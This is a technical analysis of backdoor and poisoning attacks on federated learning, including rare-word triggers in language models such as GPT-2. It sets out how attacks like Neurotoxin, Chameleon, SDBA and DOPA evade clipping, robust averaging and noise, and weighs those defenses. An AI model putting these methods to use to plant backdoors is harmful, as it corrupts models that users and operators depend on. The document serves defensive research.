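A norm bound limits how far each update can move the model, but a backdoor can survive if it needs only a small change, or if the attacker participates often enough to make a large change in small steps. A backdoor is also more likely to survive if it uses inputs that honest clients rarely train on or weights that they rarely update, because their updates then do little to reverse the change.

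### Backdoors on rare inputs

In the handwriting experiments of Sun and colleagues, honest clients held correctly labelled copies of the images the attacker targeted. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues targeted inputs that honest clients mostly don't have. The paper's subtitle, *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, is a reply to the title of Sun and colleagues' paper.

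They call a set of inputs "p-edge-case" if every input x in it has a probability of at most p in ordinary data, for some small p above zero:

$$P_X(x)\le p$$

The attacker can attach any label to these inputs. The definition leaves out inputs with zero probability because those are easier to detect. One example is a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane. A normal model would probably recognise it as a plane, but the CIFAR-10 dataset contains no planes with that airline's paintwork.

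Such backdoors fade slowly because few clients can correct them. If one client in 10,000 has a correctly labeled picture of such a plane and the server picks 100 clients per round, it will pick a client with that picture about once every 100 rounds. Ordinary accuracy tests are also unlikely to include the affected inputs. Few users ever encounter these errors, though, and Wang and colleagues expect the harm to fall on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting or traditional dress.

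### Why can a small change be enough?

Wang and colleagues prove a link between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a finished model. Suppose that altering each of q edge-case inputs by less than r is enough to make the model give the attacker's label. Then there is a backdoored model that gives those labels to the unaltered inputs, treats the ordinary inputs as before, and differs from the original in only one layer. The change to that layer's weights $W_l$ is at most

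$$\lVert W_l-W'_l\rVert\le\frac{r\sqrt{q}}{s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's responses to all inputs. It is close to zero when the responses to one input nearly equal a weighted sum of the responses to others, which makes it hard to change the output for that input alone.

The preprint of *Attack of the Tails* (2020) sketches the proof. The change in weights must not affect the layer's response to any ordinary input, and must have the same effect on each edge-case input as the adversarial alteration would. These requirements form a system of linear equations, and its smallest solution gives the bound. With r = 0.1, q = 100 and $s_{\min}$ = 1, the change is at most 1 in length. An attacker limited by clipping to 0.1 in each round it joins could cover that distance in ten such rounds if other clients' updates didn't counteract the change.

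The theorem applies to fully connected ReLU networks with weight matrices of norm at most 1. It also requires the layer's responses to all the inputs, both ordinary and edge-case, to be linearly independent. A layer with 2,000 units can't satisfy this for more than 2,000 inputs, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. So the proof doesn't cover a full training set of realistic size, although an approximate version might still hold. The theorem also shows only that a nearby backdoored model exists. The attacker still has to find that model and move the server's model to it while honest clients keep training.

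A second part of the theorem explains the focus on rare inputs. The closer an edge-case input is to an ordinary one in that layer, the more the weights must change, because the same weights have to produce different outputs from two similar responses.

Wang and colleagues also prove that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This worst-case result is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a backdoor in a particular keyboard model.

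### The edge-case experiments

The table lists their five tasks. One attacker took part in every tenth round, or every fourth on ImageNet. The last column gives the attacker's share of all updates, which equals the ε at which attackers would appear equally often under random sampling.

| Task | Clients | Per round | Backdoor | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest planes become "truck" | 1% |
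| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records become "1" | 0.33% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional dress get an unrelated label | 2.5% |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos becomes "negative" | 1% |
| Reddit next word | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens get a negative ending | 0.1% |

The Reddit attacker is the most realistic, and controls the same share of clients, 0.1%, that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning. But Wang and colleagues tested defenses only on CIFAR-10 and the digit and tweet datasets, not on Reddit.

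On CIFAR-10, data poisoning got past norm bounding and the geometric median because the attacker could add a little of the backdoor in each round it joined. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attack because training on the poisoned data produced unusually long updates. On the tweets, Krum still worked but Multi-Krum didn't. Model poisoning with a carefully chosen update length got past all four defenses. Krum even helped the attacker, because it keeps only one update per round, and if that update is malicious, no honest updates dilute it.

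Enough noise stopped the CIFAR-10 backdoor, but it lowered the model's accuracy. Accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than accuracy on the main task. Krum never selected the honest clients who held such planes.

Wang and colleagues then gave correctly labelled edge-case examples to some honest clients. The attacker held half of the examples in one version, with the rest shared among about 2% of honest clients, and a tenth in another, with the rest shared among about 5%. The backdoor weakened on all five tasks as honest clients held more of the examples, but it was still fairly strong when the attacker held half. In that version, a client who could correct the error took part in about one of every five rounds on CIFAR-10, twice as often as the attacker. Occasional correction therefore isn't enough to stop the backdoor, which weakens one of the conditions behind the reassuring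 claim.

They also varied the attacker's share of clients on CIFAR-10 from 0.5% to 5% (one client to ten). Fewer attackers took longer to plant the backdoor. In a separate test with a fixed schedule, the attacker appeared as rarely as once every 100 rounds, supplying 0.1% of updates. They concluded that even rare attackers succeed if training lasts long enough. These runs used data poisoning with no stated defense, so they don't show whether such a rare attacker would also succeed against clipping.

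### One attack or many?

Lycklama and colleagues, who built the RoFL system for checking hidden updates, tried to explain why Sun and Wang had reached opposite conclusions. They compared typical targets (ordinary 7s and green cars) with rare ones (European-style 7s and Southwest planes), and attacks in a single round with attacks in every round. The digit task had 3,383 clients with 30 per round, and CIFAR-10 had 100 clients with 40 per round.

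Without a norm bound, a single attack planted both the typical backdoor and the rare one. Honest training almost removed the typical backdoor within a few rounds, but the rare one lasted at least 200 rounds on the digit data. With a bound, a single round of attack planted neither backdoor.

The attacker then controlled one client in every round, with the bound at 1.5 times the median update length. Typical backdoors stayed below 10% accuracy throughout training, while rare ones reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. The model learned the attacker's labels for images of random noise almost perfectly in under 100 rounds, presumably because no honest client had similar images. An attacker could also plant rare backdoors by poisoning data, without breaking into the training software.

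Typical backdoors needed far more attackers to succeed. On the digits, their success rate stayed near zero when attackers made up as much as 6.6% of the participants in each round, and passed 50% when they made up 26.7%.

An attacker can also make a typical input rare by adding an artificial trigger. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the typical images, backdoor accuracy under the bound rose by more than 85 points on the digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with Naseri and colleagues' EMNIST result, where a bound of 3 held a white-pixel backdoor to 7%. A single corner pixel may be harder to learn than a larger pattern.

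Lycklama and colleagues argue that norm bounding can't stop persistent attacks on rare inputs without stopping the model from learning honest clients' rare data. A model that can memorise one person's unusual handwriting can also memorise a false label for it. In line with this, Wang and colleagues found that larger versions of their models were easier to backdoor.

They still recommend norm bounds. Without one, a single compromised client can plant a backdoor if it is picked even once, which is likely in a long training run. A norm bound forces the attacker to participate repeatedly, which they say would take more than 1% of clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system.

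The 1% figure is a judgement, since their persistent attacker supplied 2.5% or 3.3% of the updates in every round. It may be too high, because Wang and colleagues got past clipping with about 1% on CIFAR-10 and the tweets. But the general argument seems right. In the digit task, an attacker at ε = 0.1% would appear once every 33 rounds on average and need about 2,500 rounds to make 75 appearances. At 0.01%, the gap would be 333 rounds and the total about 25,000. If a rare backdoor fades over a few hundred rounds, the attacker at 0.1% might still make progress, but at 0.01% most of the effect of each appearance would probably fade before the next.

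### How long does a backdoor last?

An attacker who can't stay until the operator releases the model needs a backdoor that lasts. Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its accuracy stays at or above 50% after the attacker leaves. Their attack, Neurotoxin, avoids changing the weights that honest clients change most. They clipped updates in all their experiments, using the lowest bound that didn't slow honest training.

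Neurotoxin extended a backdoor's lifespan most when the backdoor faded fastest under a plain attack. With a trigger of three common words, the lifespan rose from 78 rounds to 123. With a single common word, which honest clients retrain all the time, it rose from 32 to 122.

Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, explain a backdoor's durability by the images in honest clients' data. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify green cars as birds. Honest clients' images of ordinary cars weaken the backdoor because they resemble green cars but have the correct label, while their images of birds strengthen it because they reinforce the label the attacker wants. Dai and Li confirmed this on a similar backdoor by removing each kind of image from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without the ordinary cars and faded sooner without the birds. Their attack therefore trains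 the model to represent the poisoned images as less like cars and more like birds.

On CIFAR-10, a Chameleon backdoor for cars in front of striped walls lasted 1,106 rounds, while the best earlier attack lasted 283. For cars with racing stripes, which vary more in position and colour, Chameleon lasted 264 rounds and the best earlier attack lasted 70. Dai and Li say they used the "maximal" norm bound that didn't damage training. They probably mean the strictest such bound, because loosening a bound never damages honest training, so there would be no largest one. If they did use a loose bound, the results are weaker evidence about clipping.

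Choe, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SDBA*, changed only selected layers of language models. The table compares lifespans on a server that clips.

| Task | Rounds with an attacker | Plain attack | Neurotoxin | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, small model, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 | Not tested |
| CIFAR-100, bicycles on black backgrounds | 150 | 133 | 112 | Chameleon: 661 |
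| Reddit, small model, τ = 3 | 100 | Not reported | 61 | SDBA: 107 |
| Reddit, GPT-2, τ = 0.3 | 30 | Not reported | 423 | SDBA: 561 |

(The formula in *SDBA* counts from the start of the attack, but the text counts from the end, which fits the numbers better.)

Neurotoxin did slightly worse than the plain attack on the CIFAR-100 bicycles, so it isn't always better. The GPT-2 result is more worrying, because the backdoor lasted for hundreds of rounds after 30 rounds of attack.

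Adding light noise to clipping shortened all these lifespans. Chameleon's fell from 661 rounds to 150 on the bicycles, and SDBA's fell from 107 to 25 on the small language model and from 561 to 380 on GPT-2. In another Reddit test, noise cut a plain backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise weakens Neurotoxin more because it disturbs every weight, including the ones that honest clients don't change, which supports the earlier guess about why noise helps.

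*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) proposes a different way to remove backdoors that need only small updates. The method combines clipping with a form of further training that removes backdoors from centrally trained models but fails in federated learning when used alone. To stop attacks with large updates, it relies on robust averaging or on detecting suspicious updates.

The durability experiments give the attacker a big advantage that the headline percentages don't show. Zhang and colleagues count 150 malicious updates out of 300,000, a realistic-sounding 0.05%, but the attacker appears to have sent them in consecutive rounds, as one of 100 clients each time. Random sampling with ε = 0.05% would spread the same 150 appearances over about 3,000 rounds, giving honest clients an average of 20 rounds to undo each one. For an average of one attacker per round of 100 clients, ε would have to be 1%. In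 the tests with ten clients per round, including all of Dai and Li's, it would have to be 10%.

These lifespans therefore show how slowly a backdoor fades once it is in place, but not that an attacker with 0.05% of clients could put it there.

### Rare words

Word embeddings are an especially easy place to hide a backdoor, because honest clients barely change the embeddings of words they don't use. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, planted backdoors by changing only the embeddings of a few very rare trigger words, which takes an update with only a small norm. The attacker also trains these embeddings against several earlier versions of the shared model, so that the backdoor keeps working as the other weights change.

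This attack makes little sense for a keyboard, because users would almost never type the trigger. Yoo and Kwak have in mind systems that process text from strangers, such as a news recommender that promotes any article containing the trigger.

The experiments used 100 clients, with ten per round. On a dataset of newsgroup posts with 1% of clients compromised, they clipped updates to a norm of 0.5, the strictest bound that didn't reduce ordinary accuracy. The backdoor reached nearly the same final accuracy as without clipping. Adding enough noise to noticeably harm the main task still left the backdoor's accuracy at about 75%.

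The coordinate-wise median stopped the attack. Almost every honest client sends a change near zero for a rare word's embedding, so the median is near zero too, whatever one attacker sends. The backdoor's accuracy rose noticeably only once 20% of clients were compromised. Multi-Krum also worked while attackers made up less than 10% of clients, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about seven points. Robust averaging is therefore clearly better than clipping against this kind of backdoor.

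Yoo and Kwak also tried much rarer attackers. Without clipping, the backdoor exceeded 90% accuracy on short film reviews with an attacker share of ε = 0.1%. That share is less than one client, so they simulated it by having an attacker appear once every 100 rounds, or about twice in a 200-round run.

The server's use of momentum may have helped the backdoor survive. Momentum repeats part of each round's change in later rounds, and at the paper's setting of 0.9 the total can approach ten times the original change (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...). It amplifies honest updates equally, but hardly any honest updates affect a rare word. The earlier limit of ητ/n for one malicious update assumes a server without momentum, so an operator who uses momentum at this setting should allow for a total effect up to ten times as large.

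Harder tasks needed more attackers. Yoo and Kwak had to compromise 3% to 5% of clients to make a headline-writing model produce a specific fake headline, and its output matched that headline word for word 63% and 85% of the time. They acknowledge that attackers may control a far smaller share in systems with more than 10,000 clients.

### A single client

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, report success with one compromised client out of 100. That is 1% of the population, a hundred times the realistic limit for model poisoning. The server picked ten clients per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the compromised client would be picked about five times on average.

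The trigger is a small patch of pixels in the corner of an image. The attacker simulates several honest clients with different data and training speeds and looks for a patch that fools all the resulting models. The table shows how often the patch produced the attacker's label on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten rounds after the attack.

| Attack | Compromised clients | τ = 1.0 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
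| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| A3FL, an earlier attack with an optimised trigger | 1 | 99.2% | 23.7% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 90.6% |

With τ = 0.1, equal weights and η = 1, five appearances can move the model by at most 5 × 0.1/10 = 0.05 in total. That seems a surprisingly small shift to create a backdoor that works nine times out of ten.

Part of the explanation is that the patch can work without any backdoor. Qin and colleagues tried one on a clean model, trained without malicious updates, and it succeeded 50.4% of the time. So the attacker's updates probably raised the success rate from about half to 91% or 100%, and much of the remaining success came from the patch acting as an adversarial example. DOPA's 42.8% success rate against Krum is no better than the patch's rate on the clean model. In some of the Krum runs, the server never accepted a malicious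 update.

The updates did matter on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset, where the patch succeeded 0.9% of the time against Krum and 90.5% of the time against clipping. Oddly, it succeeded less often with no defense (78.0%) than against clipping. Qin and colleagues used one fixed random seed for all their attack experiments, so differences of this size may be chance. The number of times the server picks the attacker is random, and could easily be three or seven instead of five.

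Clipping worked much better against Neurotoxin. Ten clients were compromised, and an average of one took part in each of the 50 rounds. The backdoor succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defense and 3.4% with a bound of 1.0. Qin and colleagues say that Neurotoxin needs a longer attack, and that extending the attack gave results similar to those of Zhang and colleagues.

### How realistic are these attackers?

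The next table lists the attackers who faced clipping. It compares each attacker's average share of updates during the attack with the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning and the 0.01% they allow for model poisoning.

| Study | How often an attacker appeared | Share | Multiple of 0.1% | Multiple of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every tenth round | 0.33% to 1% | 3 to 10 | 33 to 100 |
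| Lycklama and colleagues | Every round | 2.5% to 3.3% | 25 to 33 | 250 to 330 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every round for at least 40 rounds | 1% or 10% | 10 or 100 | 100 or 1,000 |
| Dai and Li | Every round for 40 to 230 rounds | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Choe and colleagues, Reddit | Every round for 30 or 100 rounds | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Yoo and Kwak | About every tenth round | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| Qin and colleagues | About five times in 50 rounds | 1% | 10 | 100 |

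None of these tests combines clipping with randomly sampled attackers who make up 0.1% of clients or less. The two closest, on Reddit posts and film reviews, used 0.1% but no clipping. We know that norm bounding fails against rare-input and rare-word backdoors at around 1%, but we have to extrapolate to the levels that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, which are 10 to 100 times lower.

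It's hard to imagine an attacker compromising 1% of a billion phones. But in the smallest Gboard population, 1% is only about 8,000 phones, and an attacker with a strong reason to change the keyboard's suggestions in one language might consider that feasible.

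## What happens when clients' data differ strongly?

When honest clients hold very different data, their updates differ in both length and direction. If the lengths vary widely, it is hard to find a norm bound that limits attackers without also limiting honest clients. Differences in direction are mainly a problem for robust averaging, because a rule that discards unusual updates also discards those from honest clients with unusual data.

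### Honest updates of different lengths

Suppose a round has nine honest clients and one attacker. Eight of the honest clients send updates of length 1, and the ninth, whose data are unusual, sends one of length 4. As in the earlier example of loose and tight bounds, the honest updates all point in the same direction, and the attacker sends the longest update the bound allows in the opposite direction.

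| Norm bound τ | Combined honest push | Ninth client's share of it | Attacker's push relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9 | 11% | 11% |

The last two columns are identical because the attacker can always send an update as long as the ninth client's, so any influence the server leaves to that client is also available to the attacker. The bottom row shows what happens when an operator sets the bound at the median length. The attacker is weakest there, but the ninth client loses three quarters of its update.

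The attacker also benefits when honest updates point in different directions. If nine honest updates of length 1 all point the same way, their sum has length 9. If they are at right angles to one another, their sum has length 3, so an attacker's update of length 1 is a third as long as the honest sum instead of a ninth.

### Honest updates that disagree

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows how robust averages can fail with no attacker present. Suppose five clients send an update of +1 for a weight and four send −1. The average is about 0.1, a reasonable compromise. The median, the geometric median and Krum all give +1, the same result as if the other four clients had not taken part.

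A small minority fares even worse. If seven clients send 0 for some weight and two send 1, because only those two have pictures of a rare object, the average is 0.22. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values. The median stopped the rare-word backdoors of Yoo and Kwak in this way, and it would also stop the few honest people who use a rare word from teaching it to the model.

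### How different are the clients in these studies?

Most studies create heterogeneity artificially. A common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. Its parameter, written β here, sets how even the shares are. With ten classes, the average chance that two random examples from the same client belong to the same class is

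$$\frac{\beta+1}{10\beta+1}$$

Dividing 1 by this chance gives a rough "effective number of classes" per client. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried values of β from 5 down to 0.01. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a backdoor attack with barely visible triggers, used β = 0.7.

| β | Chance of the same class | Effective classes out of ten | Where used |
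|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 8.5 | Peng and colleagues |
| 1 | 18% | 5.5 | Peng and colleagues |
| 0.7 | 21% | 4.7 | Qiao and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4.0 | *Attack of the Tails* |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.8 | Peng and colleagues |
| 0.01 | 92% | 1.1 | Peng and colleagues |

(Some researchers divide each class among the clients instead, which gives similar mixes when there are many clients.)

Other datasets come with a natural split by user. In the handwriting datasets, each person has a different style, but nearly everyone writes all ten digits, so the differences between clients are fairly mild. Data from phone users who type in different dialects or about different subjects probably differ more.

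The studies that support simple defenses used clients with different data, but the results suggest that the differences were moderate. On Sun and colleagues' digit data, a bound of 3 affected few honest updates. On Shejwalkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 split, using the median lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points when there was no attack. It lowered accuracy by 18 points in the more uneven test by Karimireddy and colleagues described below. Krum did much worse than the median on the CIFAR-10 split, but it uses only one client's update per round, and an update based on 50 images is unreliable even when all clients have similar data.

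### Does clipping fail on heterogeneous data?

Qiao and colleagues tested clipping on four image datasets, with ten clients per round. In each round, the server set aside the longest and shortest updates and used the average length of the rest as the bound. This weakened older backdoor attacks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but failed on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST. They attribute the failure to the length of honest updates, which was about 1.2 on FEMNIST at round 10 and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker could therefore send updates about four times as long on FEMNIST.

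This is weak evidence about heterogeneity. The two figures compare typical lengths on two datasets, whereas the problem in the worked example came from different lengths within one round. The training settings also differed. FEMNIST clients used a tenth of the learning rate, made four passes over their data instead of two, and had several hundred images each instead of 30. The attack on FEMNIST also started when the model was close to convergence, while the other three started from scratch.

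The FEMNIST clients may not have been more heterogeneous than the Fashion-MNIST clients. Each FEMNIST client held the writing of three people, who presumably used most of the same characters, while a typical Fashion-MNIST client had fewer than five effective classes. A safer conclusion is that a bound based on the length of honest updates can be too loose, whatever made those updates long. If a backdoor needs the model to move a certain distance, longer honest updates raise the bound and let the attacker cover that distance sooner.

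The attackers also appear to have taken part far more often than they would have under random sampling. They controlled 0.1% of the clients on every dataset, so random sampling would have picked one about once every 100 rounds, but the new attack worked within 50 rounds when there was no defense.

The same experiments suggest that attackers can be harder to detect when honest updates point in different directions. FLAME, which groups updates by direction and removes those outside the main group, was weaker on FEMNIST and Tiny ImageNet. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to honest updates that had little in common. But Multi-Krum stopped the older attacks on FEMNIST, where clipping had failed.

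*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) provides a cleaner test, varying only how much clients' data differ on CIFAR-10. Each client's main class made up between 10% of its data, which is an even mix, and 100%. The attacks were all untargeted. Older attacks were less able to get past the defenses when clients had similar data, because the honest updates were then also similar and a malicious update had to stay closer to them to look normal.

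The new attack by Xie and colleagues, which pushes in the same direction every round, reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing at every level of heterogeneity. Differences among honest clients help some attacks, but this one works without them. The experiment had 240 fake clients and 1,200 real ones, so one client in six was malicious. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much heterogeneity would help an attacker who controls 0.1% of clients.

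### What does robust averaging cost honest clients?

In the edge-case experiments of *Attack of the Tails*, ten of the 200 clients were honest clients who held photographs of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected them. Multi-Krum used some of their updates, but only because it rejects few updates per round and couldn't reject all of theirs if the server drew several of these clients in the same round.

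In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, 91 honest clients took part in every round. One of them had 588 extra pictures of planes from the airline WOW, correctly labelled as planes. An attacker labelled Southwest planes as trucks for 50 rounds in a row. Krum rejected both clients. It kept the backdoor weak, but the finished model couldn't recognise WOW planes. Wang and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the model's accuracy on the worst-served client's data by its accuracy on the best-served client's. This ratio was lower with Krum than with no defense.

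The noise that stopped the Southwest backdoor also reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on ordinary planes, probably because few honest updates involve Southwest planes and could correct the errors.

Wang and colleagues didn't run these fairness tests on clipping alone. Judging by the worked example, clipping would reduce an unusual client's influence but not remove it, which seems much less harmful to that client than being ignored in every round.

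Karimireddy and colleagues measured the harm on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before and split the data unevenly among the clients. In a second test, with equally common digits, 5 of 25 clients were attackers that all copied one honest client's updates. This "mimic" attack gives that client's data too much weight, and no filter can distinguish the copies from the original. A norm bound doesn't help either, because the copies are as long as the original.

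| Rule | Accuracy, rare digits, no attackers | Accuracy, mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |

An accuracy below 90% in the first test means the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. When the clients had similar data, all four rules scored at least 97.7% in that test and at least 90% under the mimic attack.

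Plain averaging was the best rule in both tests, and Peng and colleagues found a related result for attackers who only change labels. They trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which had wrong labels. When each client held a single class, plain averaging beat the trimmed mean, centered clipping (explained below) and two other defenses. When they varied β and the share of labels the attacker flipped on MNIST, plain averaging was best at β = 0.01 for every share, and at β = 0.03 for every share except 100%.

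They explain that wrong labels can move an update only a limited distance from the honest average. If honest clients already differ from one another by about as much, removing the poisoned update helps little, while removing honest ones does a lot of harm. In their analysis, the remaining error grows with ε² for the plain average but with ε for centered clipping. At ε = 10%, the guarantee for centered clipping is therefore roughly ten times weaker than the one for the plain average.

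The one-class split is an odd test, though, because the poisoned client was the only one with examples of its class. Even a perfect filter would have left the model with no correct examples of that class. The result also doesn't support using plain averaging against model poisoners, who can send an update of any size. Norm bounding looks attractive for an operator who has to worry about both mislabelled data and model poisoning. If no honest or mislabelled update exceeds the bound τ, the server computes exactly the plain average, and the bound still limits a model poisoner's update to norm τ.

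### Bucketing and centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a simple fix for robust averaging called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. With groups of two, the server averages an update from a client with unusual data with a random other update, so it stands out less. Groups of size s reduce the expected squared difference between honest inputs to the rule by a factor of s.

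Groups of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% in the test without attackers, and from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack. The geometric median improved to 97.3% and 91.2%. Krum still reached only 53.2% under the mimic attack.

With bucketing, one malicious update corrupts its whole group. If 5 of 25 updates are malicious and each lands in a different pair, 5 of the 13 groups are corrupted, so the attackers' share rises from 20% to 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing isn't guaranteed to reduce heterogeneity in a given round, since the shuffle may group similar clients together. It proposes nearest-neighbor mixing instead, where the server replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it before applying the robust rule. In its experiment, this was consistently closer to the true average than bucketing.

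Centered clipping, another method by Karimireddy and colleagues, is a close relative of norm bounding. The server starts from a guess v at the average update, such as the previous round's result, and clips each update's distance from v:

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{k}(\Delta^k-v)\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta^k-v\rVert_2}\right)$$

With v = 0, this is ordinary norm bounding. A good guess for v allows a much tighter bound. Suppose three honest clients send 9, 10 and 11 for a model's only weight, and an attacker sends −10. A norm bound of 11 leaves all four values unchanged, and their average is 5. With v = 10 and a bound of 1, the server changes the attacker's −10 to 9, and the average is 9.75.

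In the two tests above, centered clipping without bucketing reached 98.8% and 91.5%, close to the plain average. Centered clipping is less useful when honest updates have little in common, because they are nearly as far from the center as from zero. The operator must still choose τ, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave automatic tuning as an open problem.

Their convergence guarantees also rely on momentum that each client carries over from earlier rounds to smooth out the randomness in its updates. A hospital can carry momentum over, but a phone that takes part only once has no earlier rounds. Their tests used at most 53 clients.

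### A limit that no rule can avoid

No aggregation rule can always distinguish a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data. Suppose nine clients report 0 as the best value for a weight and the tenth reports 10. The right answer is the average, 1, if the tenth client is honest, and 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so whatever value it chooses will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

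Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a general lower bound. Let ζ² be the limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient (the slope of its error) and the honest average. If all clients take part in every round, then for any training method there are cases in which the final model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2\ \ge\ c\,\varepsilon\,\zeta^2$$

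where f is the honest clients' average error and c is a constant. At the best model the left side would be zero. More training doesn't help, but fewer attackers do, since the minimum error at ε = 0.1% is a hundredth of that at 10%. Robust rules combined with bucketing come within a constant factor of this limit.

The limit disappears if one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero, so an attacker's gradient stands out. Large neural networks may come close to such a fit, but Wang and colleagues found that larger models are easier to backdoor.

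Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a fixed limit such as ζ² is unrealistic. Even in simple regression, honest gradients can move further apart without limit as the model gets worse. They allow for this with two constants, G and B:

$$\text{variance of honest gradients}\ \le\ G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2$$

They prove that no method can guarantee a useful model once the attackers' share reaches 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the familiar one half when B = 0, a third when B = 1, and 9% when B = 3. In their experiment on MNIST, each client held a single digit and attackers reversed the sign of their updates. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median all failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, even with nearest-neighbor mixing.

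For an attacker who controls 0.1% of clients, B² would have to reach 998 before this limit mattered. But the theorem of Allouah and colleagues assumes that every client takes part in every round. When a server draws 50 clients and one is malicious, attackers make up 2% of that round, however rare they are in the whole population.

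## Can an attacker add up many small updates over time?

A norm bound applies to each update separately, so it doesn't directly limit what an attacker can do over a training run. Suppose an attacker takes part in 100 rounds and moves the model by 0.1 each time. If all the attacker's updates point the same way and no other client's updates counteract them, the model moves by 10. If they point in unrelated directions, it moves by only about 1, because the net distance grows with the square root of the number of updates (0.1 × √100).

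### Small pushes hidden in honest noise

Honest updates vary even when all clients have the same kind of data, because each client trains on small random batches. An attacker can hide a small push within that variation and repeat it every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this defeats any rule that doesn't keep track of which client sent which update. That includes norm bounding, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For each such rule there is a training problem on which the model's error stays above the best possible error by at least

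$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, μ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model, and c is a constant. More training doesn't remove this gap. The previous section described a similar limit that arises when clients have different data, but this one applies even when their data are alike.

Like that limit, the gap shrinks in proportion to ε. The theorem also describes the worst case, assumes that every client takes part in every round, and requires a few dozen attackers if training lasts thousands of rounds. It shows that slow poisoning can work in principle, but we need experiments to measure how much damage it does to real models.

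### Older attacks partly cancel themselves

In most untargeted attacks, the attacker chooses the most harmful update for each round separately. Cao and Gong (2022) pointed out in *MPAF* that these updates can push the shared model in conflicting directions. In their attack, the attackers choose a useless model at the start, such as one with random weights, and pull the shared model toward it in every round.

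MPAF uses fake clients, which an attacker can run in bulk with phone emulators on a PC. Shejwalkar and colleagues based much of their case for a tiny ε on the cost of breaking into real phones, which this attack avoids. The attack uses no real data or knowledge of the defense, only the models that the server sends out.

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients. By default, they added 100 fake ones (9% of the total), and every client took part in every round. On the Purchase dataset of shopping records, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32 points when the server used the trimmed mean, while two simpler fake-client attacks lowered it by at most 4. With 250 fake clients, accuracy fell by 49 points. Sampling as few as 1% of the clients per round made little difference.

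One experiment combined clipping with the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy was 85% without an attack or a bound. Under attack, accuracy was 68% with the best bound found. Lower bounds weakened the attack but also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Slow training may explain some of that reduction, since the runs lasted only 200 rounds and a low bound needs more rounds or a higher server learning rate.

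Xie and colleagues later measured how much such attacks cancel themselves out. Their "flipping rate" is the share of weights that a malicious update pushes in the opposite direction from the previous round. Choosing every direction at random would give a rate of 50%. On MNIST, with a trimmed mean, MPAF's rate never fell below 35%. They also tested an attack by Fang and colleagues, which Shejwalkar and colleagues call STAT-OPT. Its rate stayed around 10% for almost 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high during that time. The rate then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

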